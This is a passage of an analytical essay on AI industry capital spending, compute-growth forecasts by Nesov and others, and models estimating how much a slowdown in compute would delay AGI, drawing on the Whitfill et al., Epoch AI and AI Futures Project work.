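The largest technology companies have since raised their spending far above the $80bn a year that Nesov used in the dot-com comparison. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks the plans of the four biggest spenders.

| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | $175-185bn | $195-205bn |
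| Microsoft | over $140bn (estimate) | $170bn |
| Meta | $115-135bn | $135-145bn |
| Total | over $640bn | $720-740bn |

*AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that the total has nearly tripled in two years. Amazon alone plans to spend roughly eight to eleven times what the largest dot-com projects cost, so Nesov's factor of three or four already looks low.

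These total budgets cover more than training systems, though. Amazon's $220bn also pays for warehouses and for data centers that serve cloud customers. Nesov's 2026 training system, at $22-28bn, is only 3-4% of what the four companies plan to spend this year. With buildings and power included, the 2028 system would cost $200bn, which is less than Amazon's 2026 budget alone, so it no longer looks borderline. If buildings add the same proportion to the 2030 system, it would cost about $1.1tn, or one and a half times the four companies' combined 2026 budgets.

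Even at the current level, the spending is straining the companies' finances. Their combined free cash flow (the cash left from operations after capital spending) was $62bn over the twelve months to September, 70% less than a year earlier. Only Microsoft had positive free cash flow in the third quarter. On October 30, companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1tn of market value. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, attributes the fall partly to the AI spending and partly to a weak forecast from the chip maker Intel.

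The companies nevertheless intend to spend more. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors, "We can fund this plan." Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1tn between them. That is about $270bn above the 2026 plans and more than four times the past year's free cash flow, so they would have to earn much more from their operations or raise outside money. Some are already relying on partners. Meta owns only 20% of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41bn, and will lease the facilities once they open.

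A rise to $1tn would also be a slowdown, since the four companies' spending would grow about 1.4x, compared with about 1.7x a year since 2024. The cost of a training system can grow faster than total spending only if the system takes a larger share of that spending.

AI companies' revenue gives another way to judge the $770bn system. Nesov estimates that a company using 5 GW for training and another 5 GW to serve customers pays at least $100bn a year for compute. Scaling that up from the $140bn system to the $770bn one gives about $550bn a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue of $81bn would reach $550bn by late 2030 if it grew 1.6x a year, and OpenAI's $50bn would need to grow 1.8x a year. Until recently, both grew much faster than that. Nesov's doubt about the $770bn system therefore implies that growth will soon drop below these rates. If it doesn't, a company with $550bn of revenue would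 surely count as the transformative commercial success that Nesov made an exception for. Most of the disagreement with AI 2027 is about this exception.

### What a bubble would do

In late 2025, Nesov considered what would happen if AI investment turned out to be a bubble. Without a bubble, Nesov expected the models of 2031 to use 200 to 400 times as much training compute as the best models available in late 2025. If a bubble burst before 2031, the figure might be up to three times lower.

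The reduction is this small because the lower end of the forecast only requires at least one company to have 2-4 GW for training and an equal amount to serve customers, which $40-80bn of yearly revenue could pay for. Google had been spending similar amounts on data centers for years. Surviving companies could also hire researchers from failed competitors and take over their half-finished sites. Nesov called $50bn in yearly revenue for the leading company by 2030 a very conservative estimate, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached that rate by November 2026.

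Making up a threefold loss would take less than a year at the old growth rate of 3.55x per year, but over three years once growth has fallen to 1.4x. A crash at the end of the boom would therefore cause a longer delay than one after which companies could quickly return to the earlier trend.

Companies can also cut back without abandoning their sites. In February 2026 Nesov noted that computing hardware makes up about 70% of a data center's cost, and that companies probably buy most of it in the last year before opening. A company short of revenue could leave the building empty and wait for the next generation of chips. This would cost perhaps $2bn per gigawatt a year, compared with $10-15bn for a working data center. Alphabet seems to have less freedom to do this. By the end of September it had committed to $924bn in future purchases, including energy and inventory as well as computing capacity,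 plus $152bn in leases and other obligations.

### From a funding limit to a supply limit

In early 2026 Nesov became more optimistic about revenue. Reasoning training had worked better than Nesov had feared in the 2025 post. Even fairly small models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI had solved some open technical problems. Nesov now thought the method did more than bring out abilities the models already had. Nesov also thought an AI company had become more likely to reach revenue of $100bn a year before 2030, and that products such as Claude Code made even $1tn plausible before 2030 to 2032.

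Such a company could afford a training system of 30 to 50 GW, but its suppliers couldn't deliver one that quickly. Nesov thought delivery would take until about the mid-2030s. Funding would then no longer be what limited compute. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a related reason to expect delays, since the largest data centers can take four or five years to build.

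Nesov also revised his estimate of the cost of staying on trend. Nvidia designed its Rubin chips to be especially fast with eight-bit numbers, which are less precise than the sixteen-bit numbers AI companies had generally used for training. If large models can be trained reliably with eight-bit numbers, a 2 GW system of Rubin chips provides the compute that would previously have required 5 GW. This matters because Nesov saw no sign that anyone was planning a 5 GW system for 2028.

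In the same early-2026 comment, Nesov gives a median of 2032 to 2033 for AGI, with a probability of about 10% a year in 2027 to 2032, notably less in 2032 to 2038, and less again after that. These numbers are consistent if the 10% is the chance of AGI arriving in a given year, provided it hasn't already arrived. Six such steps (Nesov counts 2026 and 2027 as one) leave a 53% chance of no AGI by the end of 2032.

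The decline after 2032 comes mainly from compute. Nesov thinks AGI will most likely come from an unknown breakthrough or from an ability that unexpectedly emerges at larger scale, and that more compute makes both more likely. Some breakthroughs follow quickly once the compute is available, while others take researchers several more years, so the yearly chance of AGI stays high for a while after compute growth slows. Nesov also thinks that if AGI hasn't arrived by 2035 to 2045, a lasting ban or pause becomes more likely as attitudes change. Nesov said these timelines hadn't notably changed overall, despite the higher revenue estimates. That makes sense if supply limits would have slowed compute growth anyway.

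In mid-2026 Nesov published a more detailed compute forecast in *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*. It covers pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text and other data.

| Year of model | Power used for pretraining | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Growth over previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 GW | 1.3 × 10^27 | |
| 2027 | 1 GW | 6 × 10^27 | 4.6x |
| 2028 | 3 GW | 2 × 10^28 | 3.3x |
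| 2029 | 5 GW | 8 × 10^28 | 4x |
| 2030 | 7 GW | 1 × 10^29 | 1.25x |
| 2031 | 11 GW | 2.2 × 10^29 | 2.2x |

Compute grows nearly 4x a year until 2029 and then about 1.7x a year, so the slowdown still starts about when Nesov originally predicted. Nesov doesn't use revenue in this forecast. He derives it from SemiAnalysis's projections of the world's AI data center capacity, which imply that the industry will add a fairly steady 45 GW or so each year from 2027 to 2030. A leading AI company has 10 GW at the end of 2027 and 40 GW at the end of 2030, and its total capacity goes from growing roughly 3x a year to 1.4x. These figures are guesses about what companies could do with their hardware, and a company may choose to train with much less.

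Nesov also expects that by 2031 the ideal amount of training text will be 15 times what is available, so companies would have to repeat their data about four times and make models larger to compensate. Nesov estimates that the improvement from 2028 to 2031 will be about 1.5 times smaller than from 2026 to 2028, even though the period is a year longer.

In comments from the fall of 2026, Nesov describes the same pattern in the size of the largest practical models, measured in parameters (the numbers a model learns during training). These models grew from 2 trillion parameters in 2025 to 20 trillion in 2026, and Nesov expects 200 trillion in 2028 and 2,000 trillion in 2032. Each tenfold increase takes twice as long as the one before. Nesov now places the big slowdown in compute after 2032, in what Nesov calls the conservative timeline. Because of OpenAI's Astra model, Nesov also expects AI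 that can handle the routine work of building its own successors about a year sooner than before, and considers the first prototypes plausible in 2027.

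## How far slower compute growth would delay AGI

A forecaster who accepts Nesov's slowdown in compute growth still has to estimate how much it would delay AGI. Published estimates range from about half a year to seven years, though they concern different milestones.

### A model that ties progress to compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a simple model to estimate how slower compute growth would affect AI progress, measured by METR's time horizon (here, the length of task that an AI completes half the time). From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, while compute also grew exponentially.

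In the model, the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A:

Y = F(A × C)

Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which take their own compute, E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ is how strongly additional experiments speed up progress, and β is how much harder new ideas get to find as algorithms improve. If E grows steadily, A ends up growing at λ/β times the same rate (all growth rates here are logarithmic). If training and experiments also keep fixed shares of a company's research compute, the two equations combine into one:

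growth in time horizon = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth in research compute

The factor s is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises 1% and algorithms stay the same. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates until 2025, so s must have been roughly constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons.

Whitfill and colleagues put s at about 0.45 and λ/β at about 0.95, so ten times the research compute gives a time horizon nearly eight times as long. If spending stopped growing and compute growth fell from 3.5x to 1.4x a year, time horizons would double every 26 months instead of every seven.

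The formula implies that for models built with the same algorithms, time horizon plotted against training compute should form a straight line on logarithmic scales. The researchers tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families whose models differ in size but share training methods. They inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. After they allowed each family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation.

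The largest models fell somewhat below the line. Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the largest may have had too little data for their size. When the researchers counted only the compute a well-balanced training run would have needed for the same result, R² rose to 0.949.

They acknowledge that this evidence is thin. It consists of 30 data points from two families, and even the adjusted data show signs of diminishing returns to compute at the top. The same method gives an estimate of 3.5x a year for algorithmic progress, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2x to 37x.

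### From OpenAI's budget to a delay

Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute from OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported by The Information. They assumed that price-performance would keep improving at its 2018-2025 rate and that compute growth after 2030 would stay at its 2029-2030 rate. In this projection, compute growth stays close to its earlier rate until about 2028 and then slows.

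With slower compute growth, AI that can do one-month tasks at 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, one-month tasks would come seven years later than the trend suggests. One-week tasks at 50% reliability would come two years later than the trend suggests, or seven years later if returns to compute diminish.

Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen at the slower rate. If progress drops to a third of its old rate at the start of 2028, a milestone that was due six months later arrives one year late, and one that was due three years later arrives six years late.

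Time horizons have since grown faster than the seven-month doubling trend. Anthropic's Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). For Claude Mythos Preview, from spring 2026, METR could give only a lower bound of 16 hours because the model was near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, or tenfold growth a year.

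A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. AI reaches one-month tasks in spring 2028 if each doubling takes seven months, and in spring 2027 if each takes 3.5 months. Both dates are before the slowdown has had much effect, so most of the four-year delay for this milestone disappears.

The seven-year delay at 80% reliability is harder to dismiss. If the 80% time horizon is a fifth as long as the 50% one, it must double 5.7 times to reach a month. It would get there around the end of 2027 at the fast pace but not until the second half of 2029 at the slow one, which leaves time for a slowdown to add years. METR may not be able to determine which pace is right. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

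The model also doesn't easily explain the faster doubling, because time horizons should speed up only if compute growth does. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute spending grew about 2.2x between mid-2024 and mid-2025, no faster than the longer trend. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo suggests that AI companies got a temporary boost from rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards an AI model for good answers. They can't keep scaling it up as fast once it takes most of their training compute. If Kokotajlo is right, the doubling time should drift back toward seven months.

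### Longer waits for each expansion

OpenAI's projected compute growth slows because the company planned to spend less aggressively after 2028. Epoch AI expects compute growth to slow even if investors remain willing to fund it, because larger projects take longer. Renting chips takes almost no time, and buying up to $1bn worth takes about half a year. A data center that costs $10-30bn takes two to three years, and a new chip factory takes four to five. Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to the time between planning a model and deploying it.

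Investors who fund the growth step by step therefore wait longer each time for evidence that the next step is worth funding. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had a little over $15bn of compute in 2025. If that grew 2.2x a year, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it until around 2035. Going from $15bn to $1tn takes slightly less than two tenfold increases, so the delay would be only about two years if the waits didn't accumulate.

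If spending reached $1tn in 2035 instead of 2030, it would grow about 1.5x a year on average. With price-performance improving 1.4x a year, compute would still grow 2.1x a year. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, that would lengthen a seven-month doubling time to a little over ten months, a much milder slowdown than if spending stopped growing.

Epoch AI concedes that each tenfold step might add only four months. xAI, for instance, built its Colossus data center in 122 days. OpenAI's plans so far show no sign of the slowdown. If the company has 12 GW in 2027, building that capacity will have cost around $500bn at Nesov's prices. Epoch AI also notes that companies could keep enlarging their training runs for another year or two by taking compute from other uses.

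### Why the AI Futures Project gets a shorter delay

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated how far a slowdown in the growth of compute and research staff would delay the takeoff in AI 2027, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group set its model to reproduce those dates without a slowdown, then added the slowdown it expected. The takeoff moved to mid-2028 through mid-2030, starting more than half a year later and ending about a year later.

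The group's December 2025 update has a similar figure. The group moved its forecast for superhuman coding from 2027 or 2028 to the early 2030s, and it attributes about one year of that shift to slower growth in compute and staff.

Much of the difference from Whitfill and colleagues comes from the timing of the milestones. A takeoff that starts in late 2027 is less than two years after February 2026, so the effect of slower growth has little time to accumulate. A one-month time horizon at 80% reliability was several years further off on the old trend. Whitfill and colleagues also keep OpenAI's 2029-2030 compute growth rate forever, while the AI Futures Project uses its own compute projection for the leading company.

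The two groups also disagree about whether each doubling of the time horizon will take less effective compute than the one before. The AI Futures Project thinks it probably will, since an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If each doubling instead took the same amount, and Kokotajlo's other settings were unchanged, the Automated Coder would arrive in 2034 rather than 2029. That delay is far longer than the one caused by the compute slowdown.

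### If AI does the research

Whitfill and colleagues model algorithmic progress with an equation that has no term for researchers, human or AI. The equation therefore rules out a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that progress accelerates without additional compute. They acknowledge that their forecast holds only until such an explosion begins.

They also included the number of human researchers, which had been growing 1.6x a year at OpenAI. At that rate, halving compute growth would slow the growth of time horizons by about 45% rather than 50%. But AI could add research labor much faster than hiring does. In the same formula, if effective research labor grew 4x a year and compute growth fell from 3.5x to half that rate (in logarithmic terms), the growth of time horizons would slow by only about a third.

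More labor helps less when researchers have to wait for compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models algorithmic progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling labor alone speeds up progress 1.46x, and doubling both inputs speeds it up 2x. METR had attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have expanded its research compute to supply its more productive researchers, and that AI's own share is then less than half.

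The AI Futures Project isn't confident of an explosion either. In its December 2025 model, it asked what would happen after full automation if only the AI's research taste (its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) kept improving. In the median case, each doubling of research speed took 20% longer than the last, so progress would gradually slow unless the company got more compute. In 38% of simulations, doublings took less and less time.

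Some algorithms bring large gains only in large training runs, which is another reason to doubt that software could improve indefinitely on a fixed stock of chips. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) agrees that this weakens the case for an explosion, but only slightly, because AI companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months and their training runs don't grow enough in that time to distort the measurement much.

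### How long a slowdown would take to show

A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* argued that AI progress trails compute by a few years, because companies need time to learn how to run much larger training runs and can keep finding better algorithms for a while with the chips they already have. If compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, the commenter expected progress to become obviously slower only around 2031 or 2032. The commenter also guessed, with low confidence, that if all growth in compute and hiring stopped at once, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve.

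Whitfill and colleagues leave out this lag because their model adjusts within months at current growth rates. The disagreement is largely about λ, which measures how much additional experiments speed up progress. Suppose algorithms improve 3.5x a year and compute for experiments then stops growing. If λ is 1, so that doubling the number of experiments doubles the rate of progress, that rate halves in about nine months (keeping λ/β at 0.95). It takes two to three years to halve if λ is between about 0.25 and 0.4, in which case doubling the number of experiments speeds up progress by only 20-30%. Such a small speedup seems plausible, since a company presumably runs its most promising experiments first.

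If a funding limit takes two or three years to slow AI progress, a limit reached in 2029 would hardly change a forecast of AGI by 2031, but it would matter far more to a forecast with a median of 2035.

### Evidence from late 2026

These estimates all assume a link between compute and capability, and AI companies have recently published data that complicate it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with under 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. That amount includes reinforcement learning and is less than five times the compute of GPT-4, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability.

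This is hard to reconcile with Whitfill and colleagues' numbers. If training compute hadn't grown at all, algorithms would have had to improve about 14x a year, four times the rate they estimated, to keep time horizons doubling every seven months. That case is extreme, because Anthropic's largest models probably did use more compute. But Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that training keeps a fixed share of research compute still looks doubtful.

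Kaplan nevertheless calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both statements can be true if companies find better algorithms by running many experiments. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithms account for 60-80% of AI progress. If the rest comes from training compute, and compute supplies 45% of algorithmic progress as in Tadepalli's model, then compute accounts for 56-67% of all progress. Halving compute growth would slow progress by roughly 30%, assuming research labor kept growing as before.

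OpenAI's data raise a similar puzzle. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models on OpenAI's own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model, before any reinforcement learning, predicts text it hasn't seen. It fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster, and compute growth can't have risen that much.

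The gain may have been a one-time catch-up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and used compute it already had. If so, some of the gain came from earlier spending on compute, which fits the argument that progress lags behind such spending.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that broader capability indexes show no break in trend to match the one in OpenAI's loss. The loss data are therefore weak evidence that progress no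 longer depends on compute.

### Smaller training runs than forecasters assumed

In AI 2027, OpenBrain trains a model with 10^27 FLOP in 2025 and builds data centers that can train one with 10^28. Anthropic needed at most 10^26 FLOP for most of its 2026 models. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated, with very wide uncertainty, that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. Real progress has been slower than in the scenario, but by much less than the gap in training compute would suggest.

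In response to Anthropic's disclosure, Nesov cut the estimate for a leading 2027 model from 6 × 10^27 FLOP to about 1.5 × 10^27. Most of this cut comes from counting sixteen-bit operations instead of eight-bit ones, because Nvidia's Rubin chips perform sixteen-bit operations 4.4 times more slowly. The training run would therefore still use about as many Rubin chips for about as long, and cost about as much. Nesov did halve the estimated hardware for Anthropic's earlier Opus 4 models, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips to 25,000.

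Nesov still thinks Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models used more than 10^26 FLOP. But a company that can build strong models below that level could keep training them through a severe funding crisis, since the 1 GW system Nesov expected for 2026 could complete 40 such runs in three and a half months. The company would be more likely to cut back on experiments, and the effect on its models might not show for a year or more.
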